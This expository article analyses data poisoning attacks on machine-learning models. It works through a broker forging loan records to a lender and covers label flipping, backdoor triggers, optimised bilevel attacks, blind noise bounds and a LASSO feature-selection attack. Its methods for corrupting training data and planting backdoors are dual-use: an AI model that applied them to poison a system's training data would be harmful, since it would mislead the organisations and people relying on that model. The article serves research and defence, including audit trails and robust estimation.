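# Data poisoning by attackers who get no gradient or outcome feedback

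## An attacker who can write training data but not see the result

In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts a machine-learning model's training data to make the model fail or behave in a way the adversary has chosen. This doesn't require a break-in, because companies gather training records from customers, partners, vendors and the open web, and whoever supplies some of those records influences the model. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real cases. Tay was supposed to learn language from its users but picked up offensive statements from them. An industry survey cited in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) found that firms worry more about data poisoning than about other attacks on machine learning.

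Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker has the full training set, knows the learning algorithm, and can calculate the effect of each forged record. An outsider who can only add records to someone else's database may have none of these advantages and never find out what effect the records had. Separate theoretical and experimental work examines how much harm such an attacker can still do, and many of the experiments use financial models.

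### A lender, a broker and 300 loans

Suppose a lender wants to predict which borrowers will default. It has records of 10,000 past loans, each with features (income, loan size, earlier arrears) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Supervised training means fitting a model to labelled examples like these so that the model can predict a new applicant's label from the features alone. The attacker controls an outside broker that supplied 300 of the records, so the attacker's contamination rate (the share of training records it controls) is 3%.

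Training a model means reducing its loss, a measure of how badly its predictions miss the labels. A confident forecast of repayment on a loan labelled "defaulted" adds a lot to the loss, while a correct forecast adds very little. The model's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training software moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Every record influences the parameters, including the broker's 300.

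A lender usually retrains its model repeatedly, because borrowers and the economy change. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies retrain frequently on fresh data, checking the incoming records for anomalies first and comparing the new model with a baseline before release. Poisoned records don't affect the model until the next retraining. These checks are the lender's first defence, but they have a gap because the typical pipeline splits incoming data into training and test portions after collecting it, so some of the broker's forgeries will end up in the test portion. A holdout set, which consists of labelled records kept out of training and used for testing, protects best when it comes from sources the lender trusts.

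### What the attacker has and what it lacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. For poisoning, it helps to consider separately whether the attacker can write training data, knows the data, has access to gradients, and can see outcomes.

Write access is the only capability that all poisoners share. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg et al., 2020) describes three forms of it: injecting new records, eliminating existing ones, and substituting one for another. The broker can do all three within its own 300 loans, by inventing borrowers, withholding bad loans or changing labels, but it cannot change the other 9,700. The crudest change is random label flipping, in which the attacker picks records at random, swaps "repaid"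 for "defaulted" or the reverse, and leaves the features unchanged.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the data. An attacker may know only the general shape of the problem. It may know the distribution the loans come from, meaning how income, loan size and default are related across all borrowers. Or it may have seen the 9,700 clean records. Bitton and colleagues also list an attacker with surrogate data, a separate reference set that resembles the victim's training data. A broker with years of its own customer records is in roughly that position.

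An attacker has gradient feedback if they can compute how changing a training record would change the victim model's loss. For example, a broker might compute whether slightly raising the stated income on loan 17 would make the lender's finished model worse, and how quickly. This gradient is different from the one the lender uses in training. An attacker who has the training set and knows the type of model and the training procedure can compute the gradient they need without the lender's help, by repeating the training themselves.

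An attacker has outcome feedback if it can observe the trained model's outputs, errors or profits and adjust the attack in response. Bitton and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can query the model and read its confidence scores from one who sees only its decisions. The broker could easily see the decisions by continuing to send applicants to the lender and noting which ones get a loan. If the lender retrained the model often, the broker could adjust its attack each time. A no-feedback attacker sees neither outcomes nor the gradient.

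Attackers who get no feedback still differ in how much they know. Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016), in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, introduced the blind attacker, who sees neither the training set nor any parameter of the distribution behind it. This attacker acts once, without knowing the learning algorithm, and knows only a family of distributions that includes the true one. This is roughly as if the broker knew that incomes follow a bell curve but not where it was centred. Beatson and colleagues justified the setting by pointing out that earlier work assumed either insider knowledge or an attacker who could query the learner repeatedly, and that in some settings the answers to such queries don't come back in time.

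Deng and colleagues defined the two better-informed attackers through a pair of games. In the data-oblivious game, the attacker knows the distribution and the learning algorithm, and commits to a fixed number of poison records. A challenger then draws the clean training set and trains one model with the poison and one without. The attacker wins if the poison changed the result, which in their main setting means that the two models select different features as relevant. The data-aware game differs only in that the challenger draws the clean records first and shows them to the attacker, who then writes the poison. Beatson and colleagues used the term "informed" for the attacker that Deng and colleagues call oblivious, who knows the distribution but has not seen the sample.

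| Attacker | Knowledge of the data | Gradients | Sight of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | A broad family of possible distributions | None | None |
| Data-oblivious | The distribution and the learning algorithm, not the training set | Only on a stand-in model | None |
| Data-aware | The distribution, the algorithm and the clean training set | Can compute them by repeating the training | None in the formal game |

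The first two attackers get no feedback. The data-aware attacker never sees the lender's finished model, but it can usually get feedback anyway, because it knows enough to build a copy and compute gradients on that. Keeping training data secret therefore denies an attacker gradients as well as facts about the data.

### Damage, a chosen error, or a hidden switch

Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack tries to make the lender's model misjudge borrowers in general, until the lender can no longer rely on it. A targeted attack tries to cause errors only in chosen cases, such as approving one particular applicant, while the model still judges everyone else correctly. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The broker might add the same unusual but harmless-looking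 detail to all its forged loans and label them "repaid", hoping the model will later approve any application with that detail. The attacker must also get the detail into a live application, so a backdoor requires some control over inputs after training as well as before.

Random corruption almost inevitably serves the first goal, because label flips scattered over random loans favour no particular applicant and together blur the line the model draws between good and bad risks. A targeted attack has to place its records where they will shift that line around one case. A backdoor requires repeated records with the same mark and the same label, a pattern that random flipping would destroy.

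However, more precise attacks do not always require more information. A simple backdoor has a far more precise effect than an attack that causes general damage, but Cinà and colleagues note that it requires virtually no knowledge of the target model. Some targeted attacks also do not require access to the training set. Deng and colleagues class feature collision attacks as data-oblivious. In these attacks, the adversary alters records so that a neural network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the target case. The adversary does need a network to compute those representations, either the victim's or a similar one.

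General damage is also the easiest goal for a defender to notice, because a model that is worse on everything will do worse on clean holdout loans. Cinà and colleagues say label flipping works but is not optimal, because it requires control of many records and a large batch of wrong labels invites suspicion. Alongside statistical defenses, they recommend ordinary security measures such as limits on who may change training data, monitoring, and an audit trail. The lender's audit trail could be as simple as a column that records which broker supplied each loan. If that broker's loans later look wrong, the lender can drop all 300 and retrain.

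### What feedback buys

An attacker with feedback can stop guessing and search for the worst possible 300 records. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the search as a problem on two levels:

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data (the 9,700 loans), $D_p$ is the poison (the broker's 300), $w$ is the model's parameters and $L$ is the loss. The inner level, on the right, is the lender's ordinary training on everything in the database, which produces the parameters $w_*$. In the outer level, the attacker chooses the poison that makes the resulting model do worst on $D_v$, a set of correctly labelled loans on which the attacker measures the damage.

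The two levels make this hard. The poison does not appear in the outer loss at all; it acts only through the training it has corrupted. To improve a forged loan, the attacker needs the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_v, w_*)}{\partial w_*} \cdot \frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}$$

The first factor is how much the damage changes when the finished parameters change, and anyone with the finished model can easily compute it. The second is how much the finished parameters would change if the attacker altered a poison record and the lender trained again, which depends on the other 9,700 loans and the training procedure. The attacker computes the product, shifts its records in the direction that raises the loss, updates the model, and repeats.

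For simple models, researchers can calculate the second factor exactly. For neural networks they approximate it, for example by simulating several training steps and differentiating backwards through them. Goldblum and colleagues explain that this method uses so much memory that it crafts poison records one at a time. Lu and colleagues found a less demanding method that uses second derivatives of the loss and can generate thousands of records together. They compared their attack with plain label flipping on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with poison equal to 3% of the training set, almost exactly the broker's share.

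| Model and data | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost to label flipping | Points lost to the optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18 (a deep network), CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 |

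Optimisation nearly doubled the damage against logistic regression, the simplest of the five models, and multiplied it by about 35 against ResNet-18. It took 162 hours of computing spread over eight graphics processors, while the flips took none, and it required an attacker who had the training data, the model and the training procedure. The table is a poor guide to how many defaults the lender would miss, because it covers images rather than loans and the flips on MNIST followed a fixed rule (digit *y* became 10 − *y*) instead of being random. But it does give a sense of how much damage an attacker at this contamination rate may forgo without a gradient.

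An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim's model can sometimes use a surrogate instead. The attacker trains their own model on similar data, solves the two-level problem for that model, and sends the resulting records to the victim. Cinà and colleagues describe this as the standard approach for an attacker with limited knowledge. Goldblum and colleagues recount a test in which it worked against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service, but they also report that feature collision attacks become brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings. An attacker with a surrogate still counts as a no-feedback attacker because the gradients come from the surrogate and the victim's model returns nothing.

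### The claim that random corruption is enough

In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give more credit to the attacker who has no feedback to optimise with. They compare two attacks that flip labels in training data. The first targets share-price models and ranks records by trading profit before flipping their labels. The second, an experiment on insurance fraud data, flips labels at random. They conclude that random attacks "can achieve comparable systemic failures" and apply more widely in finance because they work where "gradient or profitability oracles are unavailable". An oracle here is any source that would tell the attacker how useful a given record is.

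An attacker who picks records at random doesn't need the information that goes into ranking them. Zeng and colleagues present the choice largely as one of computing time, since ranking *N* records takes time proportional to *N* log *N* and picking them at random takes time proportional to *N*. That difference hardly matters in practice, because a laptop sorts 10,000 loans in an instant. Deng and colleagues insist on separating what an attacker must know from how much it must compute.

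A few paragraphs later, however, the survey attributes the most persistent risks to financial systems to interventions tailored to a particular pipeline, not to arbitrary corruption. The two claims can both be true if "comparable" means only that random flips can do serious harm. If it means that they do about as much harm as an optimised attack with the same number of records, then hiding the training data and the model adds little protection, and a lender should defend itself differently. The two experiments cannot establish this stronger reading, because one measures trading losses and the other missed fraud, on different data and different models. Establishing it would require testing both kinds of attack on the same task, with the same number of poisoned records and the same measure of damage. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues that came closest to this, on images, the optimised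 attack did more harm on every model they tried.

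## Adding noise without knowing the data

A blind attacker can't rank records or aim at a weak spot, because it doesn't know where the genuine data lie. Beatson and colleagues asked whether it can still do harm that no learning method could avoid. Their results limit every possible learner, whether the victim uses logistic regression or a neural network. They also had in mind a more sympathetic attacker, a user who feeds an online service made-up data to keep it from working out their income or medical history.

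In their model, every training record is a random draw from a mixture of two distributions:

$$p(z) = \alpha f(z) + (1-\alpha)\, g(z)$$

Here $f$ is the density of the genuine data, $g$ is the density from which the attacker draws forgeries, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of records that are genuine, so the contamination rate is $1-\alpha$. For the broker with 300 loans out of 10,000, $\alpha$ is 0.97. The records are not labeled as genuine or forged, and the attacker must choose $g$ in advance.

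To limit all learners at once, Beatson and colleagues use minimax risk. Suppose a learner announces its method for estimating some quantity $\theta$ from $n$ records, and an opponent then picks the true distribution on which that method has the largest average error. The minimax risk is the average error of the method that holds up best under this treatment:

$$M_n = \inf_{\hat\theta} \; \sup_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\, L(\theta, \hat\theta)$$

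When the minimax risk is low, some method does tolerably well whatever the truth is. The attacker tries to raise it so that every method does badly on at least one possible truth.

### Why uniform noise hides a difference

Suppose the lender has a much simpler task than predicting defaults. It wants to know what share of borrowers have incomes in the lower half of the range its application form accepts. The share is either 60% or 40%, and incomes are spread evenly within each half. The broker doesn't know either figure, so it invents incomes uniformly across the whole range, and half of them fall in each half. If nine in ten records are invented, the lender will see about 51% of incomes in the lower half when the true share is 60%, and about 49% when it is 40%. The difference it has to detect has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 2.

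The general proof also turns estimation into a choice between two candidates, with clean densities $f_1$ and $f_2$ and mixtures $p_1$ and $p_2$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly a record drawn from one distribution favours that distribution over the other, on average. Adding the divergences in both directions gives a symmetric version:

$$J = \int (p_1 - p_2)\,\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}\; dz$$

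The attacker wants $J$ to be small. The noise is the same in both mixtures, so it cancels in the first factor:

$$p_1 - p_2 = \alpha\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

For the logarithm, the proof borrows an inequality from Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*: for positive numbers $a$ and $b$, $|\log(a/b)|$ is at most $|a-b|/\min(a,b)$. Therefore

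$$\left|\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right| \le \frac{\alpha\,|f_1 - f_2|}{\min(p_1, p_2)}$$

Neither mixture can fall below $(1-\alpha)g$ at any point, because the genuine part of it is never negative. Putting that in place of the minimum and multiplying the two factors gives

$$J \le \frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha} \int \frac{(f_1 - f_2)^2}{g}\; dz$$

The clean share is squared because dilution shrinks both the difference in how often each kind of record appears and the amount of evidence any single record provides.

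The formula also explains why the noise is uniform. The attacker's density is in the denominator, so the bound is loose wherever that density is low. An attacker who doesn't know where the candidates differ therefore needs the minimum density to be as high as possible, and the uniform distribution achieves this.

Not knowing the data still weakens the attack. Suppose the form accepts any number and the broker, not knowing which incomes are plausible, draws from a range a hundred times too wide. Of 9,000 forged incomes, only about 90 will fall among the 1,000 genuine ones, and the lender can easily discard the rest. In the formula, $g$ is a hundred times smaller over the range of genuine incomes, and the bound is a hundred times weaker.

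The published theorem replaces the integral with the volume of the data range times the squared total variation distance between the candidates (half the area between their density curves, squared). This doesn't follow from the argument above, and it is wrong for sharply concentrated data. Suppose half the records are noise on a range of length 1, and each candidate has nearly all its genuine data in a different hundredth of that range. The true symmetric divergence is then about 4.6, but the published bound is at most 0.5. The integral form holds whether or not the data is concentrated.

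### What 10,000 records are worth

A small divergence hurts the learner through an inequality due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. If the two candidate values of $\theta$ lie $2\delta$ apart and $D$ is the KL divergence between the mixtures, then for any method the worst-case mean squared error is at least

$$\delta^2\left[\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}}\,\right]$$

The number of records and the divergence $D$ appear only as a product, so dividing $D$ by 100 has the same effect as discarding 99% of the records. In the income example, the inequality guarantees some error for up to 24 records when all are clean, and for up to about 2,500 when nine in ten are forged.

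Duchi and colleagues called this a reduction in effective sample size in their work on local privacy, in which people scramble their own data before handing them over. The term is still used in that field, for example in *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026). Beatson and colleagues apply it to poisoning and conclude that uniform noise caps the effective sample size at $n\alpha^2/(1-\alpha)$ when the data range is scaled to volume 1.

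With 10,000 records, the cap is 5,000 at a clean share of 0.5 and 111 at a clean share of 0.1. In the second case the lender has 1,000 genuine records, but it can't tell which ones they are, and together they are worth no more than 111 clean ones.

The first figure is less impressive, since 5,000 genuine records could never have been worth more than 5,000. The cap adds something to that trivial limit only when more than half the data are forged. Once the clean share passes about 62%, the cap is larger than the number of records the lender started with. The fault lies in the last step of the proof, which ignores the genuine data's contribution to the denominator. The income example is simple enough to calculate exactly, which gives a better idea of what happens at low contamination rates:

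| Clean share | Lower-half share the lender sees, if the truth is 60% or 40% | Symmetric divergence | What 10,000 records are worth | Cap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60% or 40% | 0.1622 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.97 | 59.7% or 40.3% | 0.1525 | 9,401 | 313,633 |
| 0.50 | 55% or 45% | 0.0401 | 2,475 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 51% or 49% | 0.0016 | 99 | 111 |

In this example, the records are as informative as very nearly $\alpha^2 n$ genuine ones. The broker's 300 forgeries reduce the lender's effective sample by about 600 records. The forgeries themselves account for 300, and roughly another 300 are lost because the forgeries make the genuine records less informative. A lender with 10,000 loans would hardly notice this loss. Blind noise seriously damages this kind of estimate only when the attacker supplies a large part of the data.

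### When more data helps

How long the damage lasts depends on what the learner knows. Beatson and colleagues consider an informed learner and a blind learner, both of whom know what share of the data is clean. The informed learner also knows the exact distribution of the noise, while the blind learner knows only a family of distributions from which the attacker chose it.

A learner that knows how the noise was generated can subtract it. If the lender knows that 90% of the incomes are fake and drawn uniformly, it knows that they put 45 percentage points into the lower half of the range. If 51% of all the records fall there, the genuine ones must account for the other 6 points. Genuine records make up 10% of the total, so 60% of them are in the lower half. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any sampling error by ten, and sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of records,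 so the lender needs about a hundred times as many records to be as sure of its estimate as it would have been without the noise.

Beatson and colleagues find the same pattern in standard linear regression. The smallest achievable error is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha^2$, which is 90 when the clean share $\alpha$ is 0.1, but it still falls in proportion to $1/n$. The problem with the printed theorem also affects this multiplier, so the $1/n$ pattern is the more reliable part of the result.

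A broker is unlikely to publish its noise distribution, so the informed learner is more realistic in surveys. Since the 1960s, statisticians have had respondents randomise their answers to embarrassing questions, using odds the statisticians know. Respondents can deny any individual answer, and with enough respondents the statisticians can still estimate the average accurately.

A blind learner can be much worse off. Beatson and colleagues show that when at least half the data are forged, for any two candidates there are two noise distributions that make the mixtures identical. When exactly half the data are clean, each candidate serves as the noise distribution for the other. For example, the lower half might contain 60% of genuine incomes and 40% of forged ones, or the reverse. In both cases the lender sees 50% of all incomes in the lower half, so the divergence between the mixtures is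 zero and more records don't help. The lender may be able to work out that its data came from two sources, but not which one is real.

When the clean share $\alpha$ is above one half, the paper proposes a mimic attack, in which the forgeries come from the same family as the genuine data. Comparing two candidates from that family, with the genuine and forged roles swapped, gives an effective sample size of $n(2\alpha-1)^2/(1-\alpha)$. At a clean share of 0.6, this reduces 10,000 records to an effective 1,000. The effective sample size is proportional to $n$, so it seems that enough additional data would offset the attack.

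Whether it does depends on how much freedom the attacker has. Suppose the broker still supplies 3% of the records but can put any proportion of its invented incomes in the lower half. The lender collects records forever at the same contamination rate and finds that exactly 50% of incomes are in the lower half. The true share could be anywhere from 48.5%, if all the forgeries were in the lower half, to 51.5%, if none were. More data will not narrow that range. The mimic theorem does not account for this uncertainty because it compares only the swapped pair.

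The gap can close when the attacker has less freedom. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) studies genuine data that follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. The forgeries come from bell curves with the same spread but any other centres. According to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026), earlier work implies that the error in this case can be made as small as one likes with enough data. A lender could therefore remove most of the error by collecting more records if its broker's forgeries followed such curves, but a broker forging loans has no reason to restrict itself in this way.

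### How much was already known

NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the paper's reviews. Reviewer 1 objected that the submission ignored an extensive literature on estimation from contaminated data, and wasn't sure whether earlier results already covered the paper's own. Reviewer 5 made a similar complaint and also pointed to the work of Kearns and Li (1993) on learning from partly malicious examples. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), that line of work had already found that when an adversary can corrupt examples arbitrarily, no learner can get its error much below the noise rate.

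The published version discusses both literatures, which fixes the missing citations, but its results for the blind learner still overlap heavily with earlier work. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) had already derived the best achievable error in Huber's contamination model, where the forgeries may follow any distribution, in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*. Measured as squared total variation distance, this error never drops below the order of the contamination rate squared, however many records the learner collects. They also constructed an estimator that reaches this limit without knowing the contamination rate, whereas Beatson and colleagues assume that even their blind learner knows it.

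Beatson and colleagues reply that their attacker is weaker than the one in robust statistics because it must choose its noise without knowing the true distribution. That fits their informal description of the attacker, but the mathematics of the blind-learner setting doesn't enforce it. The minimax risk there is the worst case over pairs of a true distribution and an attack, so it includes the pair that an attacker who knew the distribution would choose. The risk is therefore the same for an attacker who doesn't know the distribution, even though a real one could choose the matching attack only by luck.

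The objection is weaker against the result for the informed learner. In that case, the attacker fixes a single noise distribution before anyone knows the truth. Even though the learner knows this distribution exactly, it needs more data because of the noise. In Huber's model, the learner doesn't know the noise distribution. But the proof isn't new, since Beatson and colleagues say their analysis draws heavily on Duchi and colleagues, so the main contribution is showing that a privacy argument also describes a poisoning attack.

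Reviewer 1 also asked whether the best noise for an attacker who doesn't know the data is ever the same as the best noise for one who does. The paper doesn't answer this question. The answer would have been the most useful thing to know, because it would show when an attacker loses nothing by not knowing the data.

The reviews were a weak check on the proofs, since four of the five reviewers gave themselves the lowest confidence rating. But one of those four caught a problem with the mimic attack. At a clean share of 0.9, the attack's formula implies that 10,000 partly poisoned records are worth 64,000 clean ones. The published paper restricts this interpretation of the formula to clean shares of up to three quarters, the share at which the formula gives exactly $n$.

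### The best learner and the model in use

All these bounds are for the best possible learner on the worst possible true distribution. A lender has one model and one population of borrowers, so its losses could be larger or smaller than the bounds. Beatson and colleagues warn that the bounds may not be tight, so even the best learner might have larger losses than the bounds indicate.

A particular method can be far more fragile than the best one. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) gives the standard example, in which an adversary who moves a single record far enough can shift the average by any amount but hardly changes the median. Methods designed for contaminated data also differ in how well they handle it. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) finds that when the contamination is lopsided, the median and the Huber estimator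 converge to a wrong answer as data accumulate, while the Tukey estimator can still converge to the right one.

This theory assumes that the learner can carry out any calculation, so it leaves out some of the ways a neural network can fail. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers mixed uniformly random tokens (the word fragments that language models read) into part of the training text for Meta's Llama 4 and recorded how often training became unstable and the loss diverged. When they drew the noise from only five tokens, it made almost no difference whether those tokens were common or rare in the clean text. An attacker choosing between common and rare tokens would therefore gain little from knowing the data.

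A lender would more ordinarily use a method that ignores the possibility of poison. If 60% of genuine incomes are in the lower half and the broker adds its 300 uniformly distributed invented incomes, a plain count gives 59.7%. That error of 0.3 percentage points is smaller than the typical sampling error of about half a point in a sample of 10,000. A broker who knew that the true figure was 60%, and wanted the lender to think its borrowers were richer than they are, would put all 300 in the upper half. This would lower the count to 58.2%, an error six times as large from the same number of forgeries.

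## Knowing the population but not the training set

A broker who knows that 60% of incomes fall in the lower half of the range can do six times as much damage with 300 forgeries as one who scatters them without knowing this. This broker is a data-oblivious attacker, because the attack doesn't require seeing any of the lender's other 9,700 loans. For some tasks, seeing the training set would give such an attacker almost no further help, but for others the training set has accidental weaknesses that can't be predicted from the population, and an attacker who can look for them needs far fewer poisoned records.

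### A shift that no sample size reveals

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contaminated data in 1964. It is the same mixture of genuine and forged records that Beatson and colleagues used, written here with the contamination rate $\varepsilon$:

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\, Q$$

This time the attacker knows the genuine distribution $P$ and can tailor the forgeries, $Q$, to it.

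Suppose the attacker wants to stop the lender from telling whether genuine incomes follow $P_1$ or $P_2$. It succeeds completely if it can find forgeries for each case that make the two mixtures identical. If the truth is $P_1$, it adds forgeries wherever $P_2$ has the higher density, in proportion to the excess. If the truth is $P_2$, it does the reverse. Both mixtures then have the density

$$(1-\varepsilon)\max(p_1, p_2)$$

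The area under the higher of the two curves is 1 plus the total variation distance between them, so this density integrates to 1 exactly when the distance is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. If the candidates are closer together than that, the attacker has more forgeries than it needs and can put the extra ones in the same place in both cases, but if they are further apart, it doesn't have enough. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) uses the same threshold to find the smallest error that any method can guarantee on contaminated normal data.

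At a contamination rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.0526. The total variation distance between two normal distributions with the same spread is $2\Phi(\Delta/2)-1$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches 0.0526 when $\Delta$ is about 0.13. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, an attacker who supplies 5% of the records can hide a difference of about $4,000 in the average income, however many records the lender collects.

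The forgeries would look unremarkable because, if the true average is the lower of the two, most of them are incomes one or two standard deviations above it, where there are plenty of genuine borrowers. The lender's best policy is to report the midpoint and accept an error of about $2,000 in either case. The ordinary median does this. When every forgery lies above it, the median is $x$ standard deviations too high, where $0.95\,\Phi(x) = 1/2$, which gives $x \approx 0.066$. In a clean sample of 10,000, the typical sampling error of an average is only 0.01 standard deviations.

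*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) shows that when estimating the centre of normal data with $p$ features and $n$ records, forging a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records causes an unavoidable squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. This exceeds the sampling error, of order $p/n$, once there are more than about $\sqrt{np}$ forgeries. Ignoring constants, that means 100 forgeries among 10,000 records with one feature, or 500 with 25 features. Tukey's median, which extends the median to several features at once, achieves the best possible rate. If the median of each feature is taken separately, the error from contamination overtakes the sampling error at about $\sqrt{n}$ forgeries, regardless of the number of features.

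Seeing the sample would add little to an attack on a median. An attacker who saw the 9,500 genuine incomes would know whether sampling error had pushed the median up or down, and could push it further the same way. That error averages about 0.01 standard deviations, so the attacker could increase the damage from 0.066 to about 0.076. Similarly, the error of the covariance algorithm in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* stays within a constant multiple of the contamination rate, whether or not the attacker has seen the sample.

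### A weakness that exists only in the sample

Deng and colleagues found a task in which the sample matters much more. A hospital might have 20,000 gene measurements for each of 200 patients and want to list the few genes that affect a disease. The attacker might be a drug company that wants an irrelevant gene on the list so that it can advertise a treatment. The attacker can add forged patient records and succeeds if the list changes.

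The hospital uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. With features $X$, outcomes $Y$ and weights $\theta$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\lVert Y - X\theta \rVert_2^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n}\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term is the average squared error, and the second charges for the total size of the weights. A larger penalty $\lambda$ leaves fewer features with a weight above or below zero, and those are the features that LASSO selects. A feature $j$ stays off the list as long as

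$$\left|\sum_i X_{ij}\,(Y_i - \hat Y_i)\right| < \lambda$$

where $\hat Y_i$ is the model's prediction for patient $i$. The sum measures how closely the feature tracks the errors that the model has left unexplained. An irrelevant gene tracks them only by chance, but among 20,000 irrelevant genes a few will come fairly close to the threshold by luck.

Each forged patient in the attack has a value of 1 for the chosen gene, zero for every other gene, and an outcome of 1 or −1, so each forged row moves the chosen gene's sum by 1. If the sum on clean data is $c_j$, then $\lambda - |c_j|$ forged rows are enough to put the gene on the list, provided the attacker pushes the sum in the right direction. Nothing in these rows depends on the training set. An attacker who sees the data gains only by knowing which gene is already closest to the threshold.

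Deng and colleagues call a feature unstable if LASSO leaves it out on the clean data but $k$ forged rows could make LASSO select it. They call a distribution resilient if no single set of $k$ forged rows, fixed in advance, changes the selected features on more than a small fraction of the datasets drawn from it. A distribution can be resilient even if nearly every dataset drawn from it has an unstable feature, because the unstable feature differs from one dataset to the next.

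Suppose each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unstable. If there are 500,000 such features, a dataset has at least one unstable feature more than 99% of the time. A data-aware attacker will find one and win. A data-oblivious attacker has to choose before anyone draws the data. If it picks only one feature, it will win about once in 100,000 attempts.

The separation theorem generalizes this. For any number of forged rows and any two different probabilities, there is a problem with normally distributed data in which LASSO usually selects the right features when the data are clean. In that problem, no data-oblivious attacker wins with more than the smaller probability, but some data-aware attacker wins with at least the larger one.

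The proof closely follows the lottery example. A particular feature's chance of being unstable doesn't depend on how many other features there are, so with enough features, at least one is almost certain to be unstable. The irrelevant features all have the same distribution, so knowing the population doesn't help the attacker predict which ones will be unstable. Choosing the forged rows at random doesn't help either, since a random choice among sets of rows can't do better on average than the best single set.

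The remaining step is to stop the attacker from targeting every feature at once, and it relies on strictly limiting the absolute values of the features in a forged row to a total of at most 1. In standardised data with 500,000 features, the absolute values in a genuine row add up to about 400,000. If the attacker could write rows of that size, it could set every irrelevant feature to 1 and every relevant one to 0. Then $k$ rows would shift all the irrelevant sums by $k$, and the most unstable feature would cross the threshold whenever its sum had the right sign, which happens half the time. The attacker would succeed about half as often as one who had seen the data and used the one-feature attack.

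The published definition of resilience limits only the largest entry in a row, so it would allow this attack. The proof in the appendix uses the stricter limit on the total. Deng and colleagues suggest that the learner could enforce a limit by clipping large rows. But a learner who can't tell forged rows from genuine ones would have to clip both, and the theorem doesn't cover clipped genuine data.

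In an earlier version of the work, *Obliviousness Makes Poisoning Adversaries Weaker* (2020), Garg, Jha and colleagues also gave the data-oblivious attacker the model that LASSO had trained on the clean data. They built a problem in which this attacker still failed unless the number of rows it forged grew at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, while an attacker who saw the data needed only one row. LASSO gives every rejected feature a weight of zero, however narrowly it missed selection, so the attacker can't tell from the finished model which feature to push.

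### How large the gap was in experiments

Deng and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 300 rows and 500,000 features. They gave attackers a random share of the rows, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and averaged the results over 30 random draws. Each attacker targeted the feature that looked most unstable in the rows they could see. The attacker who saw no rows picked a feature at random and needed many more forged rows than the one who saw them all.

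The formula $\lambda - |c_j|$ gives a rough estimate of how many forged rows an attacker needs. The penalty in this experiment is about 125 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen feature would therefore need about 125 forged rows on average, since the attacker doesn't know the sign of its chance correlation. If the model's errors on the clean rows are also about 1 in size, the most unstable of the 500,000 features would need about 40. The data-aware attacker therefore needs roughly a third as many forged rows, but these still make up about 12% of the final dataset.

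The gap also appeared in two gene-expression datasets. SMK has 19,993 features for 187 smokers with and without lung cancer, and TOX has 5,748 features for 171 heart patients and uninfected people. Deng and colleagues report that even an attacker with half the data could not identify the most unstable feature, which they attribute to noise. On MNIST, where each pixel counted as a feature, the number of forged rows fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data. They attribute this to the digits being less noisy.

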